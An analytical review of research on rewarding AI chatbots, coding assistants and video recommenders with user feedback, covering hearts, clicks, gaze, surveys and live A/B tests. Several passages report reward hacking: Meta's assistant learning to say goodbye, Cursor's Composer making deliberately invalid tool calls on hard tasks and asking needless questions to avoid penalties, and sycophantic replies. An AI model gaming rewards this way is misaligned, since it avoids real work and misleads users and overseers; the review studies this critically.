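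These figures should be treated with some caution, because another AI model judged whether a revision had resolved the complaint, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human annotator. In a cleaner test, the researchers planted errors in good answers and used simulated complaints. The larger model fixed 96% of the errors with the complaint and 86% without it, while the smaller model fixed 78% with it and 43% without it.

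So complaints contain information that a model can't always work out for itself. That doesn't fully explain the earlier training results, since the same AI judge scored both of Liu and colleagues' tests, and scores rose on one and fell on the other. It also leaves open whether a complaint about one answer is useful for improving later ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI model as a filter, and it classified only 48% of complaints as applying to everyone asking the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan hasn't found a flaw in the recipe. Such requests could still help to personalise replies, which Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) attempted with simulated users in *UPSHIFT*.

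### Clicks, mice and eyes

Most people never comment on an answer, but what they do after reading it can suggest whether it satisfied them. Search engines have long treated a click followed by more than 30 seconds on a page as a sign of satisfaction. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, point out that this rule fails when an AI-written summary appears above the results. A user who clicks through and stays may be looking for what the summary left out, or the summary may have made them curious about something else.

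To find out which, they paired people's behaviour with their ratings of the summary. The ratings came from 31 recruited participants and from a pop-up question attached to 6,589 searches on a commercial search engine. A language model used the query, the summary and the pages visited to classify whether each action indicated satisfaction and to predict the rating. It predicted ratings better than the existing methods they tested. Under the definitions used here, this is a model of elicited judgements that takes behaviour as part of its input.

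Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded people's mouse movements and used webcams to track where they looked. Fifty-nine Mechanical Turk workers questioned chatbots on topics they knew a little about, and in 695 cases they chose between two answers shown side by side. A reward model that used only the text predicted 55% of the choices, barely better than guessing. A model that also used the mouse and gaze data predicted 64%. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read more of it.

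The 64% accuracy is somewhat inflated because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the choices they later tested on. Before that selection, accuracy was 61%, or about 36 more correct predictions out of 695 than the text-only model made, compared with 60 more after it.

The setting matters more than the selection because the workers knew they had to choose between two answers while the webcam recorded them. An ordinary user sees one answer and has no reason to compare it with another. When workers saw a single answer and scored it from 1 to 5, the traces explained only about 5% of the variation in scores. The researchers partly attribute this to workers who gave nearly every answer the same score, but this task was the closest the study came to everyday use.

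### When silence isn't dislike

Suppose a company records whether people copy an answer. A copy is a fairly good sign, but the absence of one is ambiguous, because many people read a useful answer and move on. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a correction. They assume that a copy requires two things, liking the answer and bothering to act:

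$$P(\text{copy}) = \ell \times a$$

Here ℓ is the chance that a reader likes the answer and a is the chance that she is in a mood to act on it. In an invented example, two answers have 1,000 readers each. The first is factual, and 70% of readers like it and half act. The second is personal advice, and 80% like it but only 5% act, since few people paste advice into a document.

| | Factual answer | Personal advice |
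|---|---|---|
| Like it and act (a copy) | 350 | 40 |
| Like it, don't act | 350 | 760 |
| Dislike it, would have acted | 150 | 10 |
| Dislike it, don't act | 150 | 190 |

The log contains only the first row. A reward model that counts everyone else as dissatisfied scores the factual answer 0.35 and the advice 0.04, although more people liked the advice.

The correction divides the silent readers between the other three rows. Among people who didn't copy, the share who liked the answer is

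$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{no copy}) = \frac{\ell(1-a)}{1-\ell a}$$

For the factual answer, the share of silent readers who were satisfied is 0.35/0.65, or 54%. Training then counts each silent reader as 54% satisfied and 46% dissatisfied. Adding 54% of the 650 silent readers to the 350 who copied gives 700, the correct number of satisfied readers. For the advice, the share is 79%, and adding 79% of the 960 silent readers to the 40 who copied gives 800.

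This worked because the example supplied ℓ and a, which a company doesn't know. The method trains one network to estimate each, uses the estimates to divide up the silent readers, retrains both networks on the result, and repeats. But the copying data only determine the product of ℓ and a. Suppose the initial estimates are that 50% of readers like the factual answer and 70% of those readers act. The product is still 0.35. By the formula, 23% of silent readers liked the answer, or 150 people. Adding the 350 who copied it gives 500, which is 50% again, so retraining doesn't correct the wrong estimate.

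Seeing many different answers can narrow the possibilities, but not to just one. The formulas treat liking and acting the same way, so swapping the two estimates for every answer fits the copies equally well. After this swap, the advice would be something that 5% of readers like and 80% are eager to copy. Wang and colleagues prove that their corrected loss is right on average if the silent readers are divided correctly, which is the hard part.

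Their tests were encouraging but used no real copies. They took three datasets with known labels for helpfulness, overall quality and harmfulness, and simulated which labels a company would see. On the harmfulness data, the corrected model explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, against 55% for a model that counted silence as dislike. For helpfulness, the figures were 31% and 12%. However, the simulated chance of acting depended only on whether the label was good or bad, not on the kind of answer, so the tests left out the contrast between facts and advice that is the reason for the correction.

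The method also assumes that people who like a given answer are no more likely to act than people who don't. It counts every copy as approval, although someone may copy a ridiculous answer to show a friend.

A company could avoid much of this problem by asking readers directly. If it asked 200 randomly chosen silent readers of the factual answer whether they liked it and 54% said yes, it could estimate the total at about 70%, give or take five percentage points, without guessing who bothers to copy. People who ignore the question would still be missing, but the company would have some direct evidence about silent readers. Similarly, the search engine's pop-up and the votes used to pick out rewards in the 2020 chatbot study each provide a modest number of judgements that help interpret a large amount of behaviour.

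### From prediction to training

A signal that predicts what people say they like can still make a poor reward. Chang and colleagues used each of their reward models to label the 695 pairs of answers, then trained eight small language models on the labels. An AI judge scored the models' replies to 300 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after this training.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy in predicting choices | Average gain in score |
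|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Text and gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Text and mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
| Text, gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' own choices | | 0.11 |

The most accurate reward model didn't produce the best policy, and Chang and colleagues suspect that the model had fitted noise in the webcam data. Unlike the workers' own choices, the predictions based on mouse movements came with a degree of confidence, which the training method could use. The last row therefore doesn't show that mouse movements reveal preferences better than people's choices do.

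Studies like these can show whether one signal predicts another, for instance whether reading to the end goes with choosing an answer, but not whether the link would hold once a model was trained to increase the first signal. Chang and colleagues fixed all their labels in advance, so the language models couldn't learn other ways to keep people reading. A chatbot rewarded in daily use whenever people read to the end might learn to put the answer in the last line. Companies train models to predict users' reactions, but *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot in production, calls the effective use of these models in reinforcement learning an open research question.

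These studies also measured people's reactions only over short periods. People rated the early chatbots after a few turns, the workers with webcams had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, and the pop-up asked about a single search. A flattering answer or a confident mistake could do well on all of these measures because the harm comes later. To learn whether a policy trained on any of these signals benefits people over time, researchers would have to let it talk to the same people for weeks and then check how they were doing.

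## Live experiments on chatbots

Companies already have chatbots that talk to the same people for weeks, and they can randomly assign those users to different versions. They mostly measure whether users then use the product more, not how the users are doing. Their published experiments are still the best evidence of how each kind of reward affects a chatbot in ordinary use.

### Training on hearts

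Users of Meta's AI assistant can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the assistant to get more hearts.

They chose hearts partly because people who give them tend to come back. New users who hearted a 10 percentage point larger share of messages on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These figures control for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but they don't show that giving hearts makes people return, since someone who likes the product will probably do both.

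The team trained a behavioural predictor on a million messages, 100,000 of which users had marked with a heart. At the natural rate, collecting that many hearted messages takes about 100 million messages. Given one message with a heart and one without, the predictor scored the hearted one higher 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the assistant that Meta had not trained for hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But the predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because users rarely heart a refusal.

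The training reward combined the heart predictor's score with scores from two preference reward models that Meta had built from annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3). The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot, giving the heart predictor a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

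| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1,280 (+28%) |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward model's score mean little because such scores have no fixed zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the reply from the version without hearts about 56% of the time.

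The 28% rise in hearts is well established, but the 9.7% rise is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can give many hearts.

Han and colleagues give no retention figures from the test. If hearts caused people to return, and the effect were proportional, the extra 0.028 percentage points of hearts would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%.

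### Why the assistant said goodbye

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, when the assistant's last message is a farewell. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The predictor correctly learned that farewells and hearts occur together, but training then rewarded farewells as if they caused hearts. One high-scoring reply said goodbye to a user who had just said hello. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

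Ending a conversation early did not lower the assistant's reward, because the reward scored each message separately and did not count the hearts that later messages could have earned.

Farewells can explain only a small part of the rise in hearts. The version with the most weight on hearts said "bye" in an extra 2.1% of messages. Even if each of these had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, the total would have risen by only about 2%, whereas it rose by 28%. Most of the rise probably came from a more cheerful tone, since the length of replies hardly changed. The rise was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Detecting when a warm tone has replaced useful advice is much harder than counting misplaced farewells.

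Fresh data would help with the farewells, because the new logs would include many that nobody hearted. Han and colleagues instead suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score.

They also tested whether it matters that people give hearts to single messages instead of comparing two. From a public set of annotators' comparisons, they kept one reply from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was 3% less accurate at choosing between replies than one trained on the full pairs. Labelling single replies therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, and the larger problem with hearts is who gives them and when.

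### Two rewards for one product

*CharacterFlywheel*, which Meta published in March 2026, covers 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built rewards from both human preferences and predicted behaviour. Annotators read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and picked the more engaging reply. A Bradley–Terry model of their choices supplied the main reward. Meta also used the product's logs to train models to predict five user behaviours, including giving a thumbs-up and continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

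In a small study, the predictors of these two behaviours mostly agreed with the preference reward model about which versions of the chatbot were better. The team still judged them unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- **Delayed feedback.** People often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows. The predictor therefore favours long answers over the questions that make good answers possible.
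- **Endings.** People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The paper compares this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- **Different uses.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can do well by recognising the use without judging the reply.
- **Earlier mood.** A predictor can rely on how satisfied the user already sounded before the latest reply.

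The last two problems may be less harmful in training than they sound. Reinforcement learning here compared several replies to the same conversation, so anything fixed before the reply would add about the same amount to every score and cancel out. The predictor would look accurate on past logs but help little in choosing between replies. These problems would become harmful if a reply could change what the conversation seemed to be about, for instance by turning a request for a picture into a flirtation.

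Comparisons avoid much of this because annotators judge two replies to the same conversation and can't skip replies that they don't react to strongly. Meta gave the two predictors a smaller role, using them to help select sampled replies for the chatbot to imitate.

Comparisons went out of date quickly, however. When annotators themselves chatted with the characters, a reward model trained on earlier batches predicted their choices in the next batch only 50% to 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In an A/B test, training on prompts from users of the latest version increased use by 10.6% compared with training on prompts from older versions.

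### The version that failed

Meta tested each public version against the current one for seven days. It measured breadth, which reflects how many days people used the chatbot, and depth, which reflects how much they did with it if they used it at all. Before release, the team calculated a win rate, which is how often the preference reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. The table gives win rates for conversations with Meta's internal testers and with ordinary users.

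| Version | Win rate, testers | Win rate, users | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user conversations but the worst result with users. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, as in the simulated over-optimisation curves. The high score came from a model of annotators' comparisons, so the result shows that a preference reward model can also fail in a live product when training over-optimises it. It is not evidence that behaviour makes a worse reward.

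Afterwards, the team set a limit of 65% on the win rate, with 60% as the ideal. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but its results give a win rate of 68.1% for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 was also above 65% and did well. Disagreement between the two win rates may be a more useful warning sign, since version 12 did much better than its predecessor on user conversations but worse on testers' conversations. Any rule is partly a guess, though, because there was only one clear failure.

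The overall record is good, but a little weaker than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, seven of eight public versions improved both breadth and depth. The full results show six, and both gains were statistically clear in only four. Some gains also had causes other than the reward. Version 9, for example, added pictures on request, and that feature alone raised breadth about as much as the whole version did.

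### What "engaging" leaves out

Meta asked annotators which reply was more engaging and measured success as engagement. The annotators' answers are elicited judgements, but in effect they were predicting what would keep people talking, which was the behaviour Meta wanted to increase. If Meta had asked which reply was better for the user, the reward model might have learned something quite different.

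At most, then, the study shows which signal is better for training a chatbot to be engaging, not which better reflects what users want. Even the conclusion about engagement rests largely on faults the team noticed in the predictors, because the paper reports no A/B test between a chatbot trained on comparisons and one trained directly on predicted behaviour.

An older experiment suggests that which behaviour to predict matters as much as whether to predict behaviour or judgements. Chai runs an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) applied best-of-n sampling to its chatbot, which generated several replies and showed users the one that a small predictor scored highest. One predictor estimated whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether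 the user would not press a button for a new reply, and a third whether both would be true. The table compares the chatbot using each predictor with the same chatbot using none, over thirty days with new users.

| What the predictor estimated | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

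The predictor that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that staying longer and choosing to return are different things, although other explanations are possible. The error margins on retention are about 4.5 points, so the second and third results are too close to rank. It is also unclear why avoiding requests for a new reply helped so much, since all three predictors reduced such requests by about 8%.

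Irvine and colleagues also tried predicting the star ratings that the app asks users to give to 5% of replies. The resulting preference reward model lengthened conversations by 1% to 10%, depending on how many stars counted as success, which was much less than the continuation predictor achieved. But conversation length is a measure that favours a continuation predictor, and the researchers didn't test how predicting ratings affected retention. Results on length may not carry over to retention, since the retry predictor barely lengthened conversations but doubled the gain in retention.

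*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper from Chai, acknowledges that retention may not match "the metrics that are of true interest", and then measures how long people spend on the app. Time spent is probably a worse guide than retention to the interests of a user who struggles to stop.

Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, compared a rating and two behaviours as rewards for the same learner. They ran a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, using a GPT-4 model to choose its words. The learner could make the robot speak slowly, normally or fast, and briefly or in detail. It tried each style and increasingly chose those that had earned rewards.

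| What counted as success | Style chosen most often |
|---|---|
| User rated the conversation 6 or 7 out of 7 | Normal speed, detailed (50%) |
| Conversation ended with thanks or a farewell | Normal speed, brief (31%) |
| Conversation had at least two turns | Slow, brief (42%) |

Fast, detailed speech did well by the two-turn measure, succeeding in 60% of 117 conversations. When the reward was a polite ending, the robot tried this style in eight conversations and failed in all of them. The three rewards ran on different days or floors, with about 480 conversations each, so differences between visitors may explain some of the results. Still, a designer would have made the robot behave differently depending on which of the three rewards they used to measure a good conversation.

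### Clicks and likes in search

Search companies have tried training on behaviour as well. Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *The Real, the Better*, used about 100,000 answers that Baidu had shown at the top of its search results. They combined users' reactions into one score:

$$\frac{\text{likes} - \text{dislikes}}{\text{page views} + \text{clicks}}$$

They first smoothed the counts so that very popular searches would not dominate. The paper describes clicks as a positive sign, but the formula puts them in the denominator. Ignoring the smoothing, an answer with 10 likes, 2 dislikes and 100 views scores 0.067 with 20 clicks and 0.050 with 60. Lowering the score for clicks might be sensible if people click because the answer was incomplete, but it contradicts the stated reason for including them.

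Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of using the data. In the first, they trained a model to predict users' reactions and used its predictions as the reward. In the second, they told the chatbot which reaction to aim for and trained another model to distinguish real combinations of question, answer and reaction from combinations containing the chatbot's new answers. The chatbot earned reward when this model classified its combination as real. Once deployed, the chatbot would always aim for the best reaction.

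Annotators were less satisfied with the chatbot trained with the plain predictor than with the model it started from. In their judgments, the second method did about as well as training on annotators' comparisons, and applying it after that training improved the chatbot further, with 19% of comparisons won and 6% lost. When GPT-4 served as a separate judge, neither method showed a significant benefit.

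Baidu's study took its reward from users and relied on annotators to judge whether it had worked. *CharacterFlywheel* did the reverse, taking its reward from annotators and using users' behaviour to evaluate the result. Neither study tested its chatbots on both measures in a way that would show whether one kind of reward is better overall.

A newer shopping assistant at Alibaba suggests questions for customers to ask next, and its main reward comes from an AI judge rather than from clicks. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Over Clicks*, point out that a customer may click a suggestion that the assistant can't answer. They first trained the model to imitate sets of suggestions in which customers had clicked at least one. The AI judge then scored each new suggestion on whether the assistant could answer it, whether it was factually sound and whether it added anything useful. The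 reward multiplied the three scores, so high scores on two could not offset a very low score on the third.

In a live test, the final version increased chat activity by 6.8% and orders by 8.5% over an earlier version trained with reinforcement learning. Rewarding quality can therefore go along with more engagement and sales. But the test did not include a version trained to maximise clicks, so it doesn't show that judged quality is a better reward than clicks.

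### Code that people accept

Coding assistants get steady feedback from programmers. The code editor Cursor suggests edits as someone types, and the programmer presses Tab to accept one. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains its model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor can deploy a new version and collect data on it within two hours.

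The reward comes directly from what the programmer does, without a separate behavioural predictor. In a simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model should therefore show a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. By choosing these numbers, designers decide that one useful suggestion makes up for three unwanted ones.

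The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, unwanted suggestions would have fallen from 70 to about 49.

Designers also have to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method that records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This version therefore records a rejection even when the programmer is still reading a long suggestion after ten seconds.

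Acceptance rate can also be the wrong target. GitHub originally optimised its Copilot assistant for it, but according to the company's *The road to better completions*, this risked favouring many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code, a figure that rose by 20% with a newer model. When GitHub rewarded longer suggestions, an early version trained with reinforcement learning filled its code with unnecessary comments.

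Cursor applied a similar approach to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often and that users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new version was also 10% faster, which may account for some of the improvement. At Chai, adding a one-second delay to every reply shortened conversations by 3%.

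Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. Cursor initially discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command for reading a file, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask unnecessary clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. In both cases, as when the smaller model showed no suggestion, acting had a negative expected reward, so an option worth zero was better. Cursor intended this effect for unwanted suggestions, but it also gave Composer an incentive to avoid difficult programming tasks.

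Meta's thumbs-up predictor had the opposite fault and undervalued clarifying questions. Both rewards depended on whatever followed a question rather than on whether the question was needed.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live use, because people trying to finish their work notice when something goes wrong. This is a good argument about broken tool calls, but it is weaker when users don't notice the fault or enjoy it, as with plausible code containing a hidden mistake or flattery.

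Accepting code is still probably closer to the true objective than giving a heart. A programmer has a reason to refuse bad code because she may soon have to repair it, while a user who gives a heart to a bad reply faces no such consequence. Nearly every suggestion also leads to a recorded decision, whereas users give one heart per thousand messages. And code has to run, however it seemed on first reading. When someone wants comfort or company, a heart may be the better signal, because how the reply feels is part of what she wants.

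The advantage is smaller when programmers accept code before testing it or without understanding it. Checking whether the code is still there later catches some of these mistakes, but a security flaw can stay in a program unnoticed for years, and it may harm customers who never saw the suggestion. A company could look for such problems by tracking how often accepted code later needs repair, but Cursor and GitHub give no such figures in these accounts.

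## Live experiments on feeds and recommendations

A feed or a recommender chooses among items that already exist, so researchers can change what the ranking optimises for without changing the rest of the product. *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (Zhao, Harper and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment of this kind on MovieLens, a website that recommends films. Members can give a film up to five stars, click it for details, add it to a wishlist or mark it "not interested". In 2017, 1,508 members accepted an invitation to try a new recommender. The researchers randomly assigned each member to one of six recommenders, with about 250 members in each group, and recorded what they did for a month.

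One recommender learned only from films that members had rated and predicted how many stars a member would give. A film's score therefore did not rise just because members were likely to react to it, as it would have with Meta's heart predictor. This makes the recommender close to a preference reward model, although members chose which films to rate. Another recommender used the same type of model to predict whether a member would take a positive action, which meant rating a film at least four stars, clicking on it or adding it to a wishlist. A third blended the two predictions and adjusted the blend to get more positive actions.

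| | Ratings | Actions | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per member | 9.6 | 13.1 | 14.1 |
| Views of further recommendations | 41.8 | 72.6 | 48.4 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Average satisfaction score | 2.89 | 3.03 | 3.00 |

Predicting actions doubled the rate of positive actions on the front page but multiplied the rate of negative ones (a rating of 3.5 stars or less, or "not interested") by 2.6. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because actions are a noisier sign of preference than ratings. Another possible reason is that people can rate only films they have seen, so a recommender that shows familiar films will collect more ratings, both high and low, without helping people choose what to watch next.

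Satisfaction did not differ significantly, but there were only about 60 answers per recommender, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Members who browsed more pages of recommendations tended to be less satisfied, perhaps because they were having trouble finding something. A company that measured success by page views would have considered the 74% rise in browsing an improvement. The blend kept most of the extra activity without a significant rise in browsing.

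The researchers also trained a recommender by reinforcement learning with a reward based on whether a member returned within a week, a signal that theory favours over time spent. Members did not return more often, and they tended to rate its suggestions as less accurate and less attractive, though the differences in ratings were not significant. People return to a film website for many reasons, and a simple model could not identify which returns the recommendations had caused.

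### Asking what matches people's interests

MovieLens members mostly rate films, but people watching short videos rarely rate anything, so a company that wants their judgement has to ask for it. In January 2026 Meta described how it does this on Facebook Reels. Each day it picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with five possible answers.

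Thousands of people answer each day, but their answers cover a tiny share of what Reels shows. Meta therefore trains a small model to predict the answer for any viewer and video. Its inputs are mainly probabilities that the main ranking model has already computed, such as the chance of a like, along with some features of the viewer and the video. This is a preference reward model because it learns from people's judgements. It resembles Milli, Belli and Hardt's method for Twitter, but Meta asks people directly instead of assuming what one button means.

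Meta compared the model with the rule of thumb it had previously used to infer interests:

| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of the videos it picked that matched) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of the matching videos that it picked) | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy (share of all videos it judged correctly) | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Both columns imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos matched the viewer's interests. A rule that always predicted "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The survey model is more accurate than both, but more than a third of the videos it labels as matches don't match.

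Reels gives videos with a high predicted match a modest boost and demotes those with a low one. In A/B tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure.

The better ratings are a useful check because viewers gave them after the ranking had changed. If the new ranking had mainly promoted videos that the model overrated, the ratings would not have improved. But the test used the same question as the training, so it can't show whether matching people's interests is the right aim. For example, someone trying to give up gambling may say that a betting video matches her interests very well.

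### Asking whether people will come back

In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), another group at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) asked viewers how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Separate groups of viewers, similar in size, answered either the interest question used on Reels or the question "Was this video worth your time?"

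The researchers then predicted who would watch videos on the platform the next day. Their baseline model used each person's activity over the past 28 days, their activity that day and their reaction to the video. The table shows how often the predictions were right with and without each survey answer.

| Information used | Everyone | People with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background | 78.0% | 73.0% |
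| Plus intention to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the intention to return made a significant difference. Among people with little history, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, comment or share did.

This is good evidence that people can forecast their own behaviour, but ranking requires predicting which of two videos is better for the same person. Someone who opens the app every evening may answer "very likely" after almost any video, so her answer helps predict that she will return but doesn't help choose what to show her. Conversely, the interest question barely helped to identify who would return, yet Meta reports that ranking by it improved retention on Reels.

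The live test suggests a wide gap between predicting users' survey answers and ranking videos. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict the answers, excluding neutral ones. The feed then boosted videos with a predicted chance of a positive answer above 76%, demoted those below 38% and left the rest alone. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (± 0.026%), or about one extra session in 3,300. The effect on unwelcome videos was much larger, with "not interested" responses falling by 2.6% and reported content by 1.4%. The researchers do not give the change in survey answers and acknowledge that a two-week test can't establish long-run value to users.

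These viewers, like the annotators of Meta's character chatbot, were in effect predicting the behaviour the company wants more of. A person who opens the app more often than she would like can truthfully answer "very likely".

### One answer in ten thousand views

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks viewers directly, "Are you satisfied with this video?" They can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of the people who see it respond. Fewer than one view in 10,000 therefore produces an answer.

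If a network trains on these answers together with billions of clicks and watch times, it learns little from the answers because the behavioural data far outnumber them. Li and colleagues gave the answers their own small set of parameters, which the behavioural data could not overwrite. This part of the network learns from pairs of videos with different answers, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The main ranking model still learns from behaviour, but an added term in its training pushes it to agree with the answers.

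Kuaishou tested the result for seven days in two parts of its product:

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

The control group used the existing ranking model, which had neither the answers nor the extra parameters, so some of the gain may come from the larger network. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so the answers don't cover videos that people swipe away at once, which Bakhshi and colleagues deliberately included.

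### A preference score made of behaviour

Kuaishou has also run one of the few live comparisons between a reward model and direct feedback from users. Its OneRec system generates codes that stand for videos, much as a language model generates words, and reinforcement learning trains it to generate better ones. The main reward, which the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) calls a "Preference Score", or P-Score, comes from a network trained on clicks, long views, likes and other logged behaviours. The report calls this network a reward model, but the P-Score is a behaviour-based reward because nobody judged anything to produce the training labels. The same is true of *PrefRec*, where a script generated the preferences.

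The report presents the P-Score as a replacement for the usual weighted sum, which it criticises for treating everyone alike. A single output, p, learns to match all the behaviours at once:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_k w_k\big[y_k \log p + (1-y_k)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Here y_k is 1 if the viewer performed behaviour k and 0 if she didn't, and w_k is a weight that the designers adjust. For a given viewer and video, the average loss is smallest when

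$$p = \frac{\sum_k w_k P(k)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If the network fitted its data perfectly, the P-Score would therefore be a weighted average of the behaviours' probabilities, with the same weights for everyone. Suppose a like has a weight of 3 and a probability of 0.1, and a long view has a weight of 1 and a probability of 0.5. The P-Score is then (0.3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.2. A real network won't fit perfectly, but the designers still choose the weight given to a like, as they do in X's formula.

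The results depended on which behaviours were rewarded. In one test, Kuaishou rewarded OneRec only for the predicted chance that someone would view a video. After this training, OneRec's gain in watch time over the company's older system rose from 1.6% to 3.2%, but its shortfall in the number of videos watched grew from 4.2% to 9.9%. When Kuaishou used the P-Score instead, both watch time and the number of videos rose. In another test, training on the policy's own latest output raised the predicted reward by 5.6% more than training on an earlier model's output, but time in the app hardly changed, which the report attributes to slight reward hacking.

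OneRec also began to show more videos from content farms, which repost other people's clips. The designers reduced the P-Score of these videos whenever their share passed a set limit. The videos' exposure fell by 9.6%, with no loss of watch time.

For the next version, Kuaishou tried a reward with no predictor. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that compares how long someone watched a video with how long they usually watch videos of similar length. Watching forty seconds of a one-minute video would be a strong result for someone who usually leaves after ten. Views in the top quarter get a reward of 1, a "dislike" gets −1, and the system ignores everything else. The table gives results on the main app, relative to the first OneRec.

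| | P-Score | Direct feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Videos viewed | +0.505% | +0.647% | +0.647% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Shares | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

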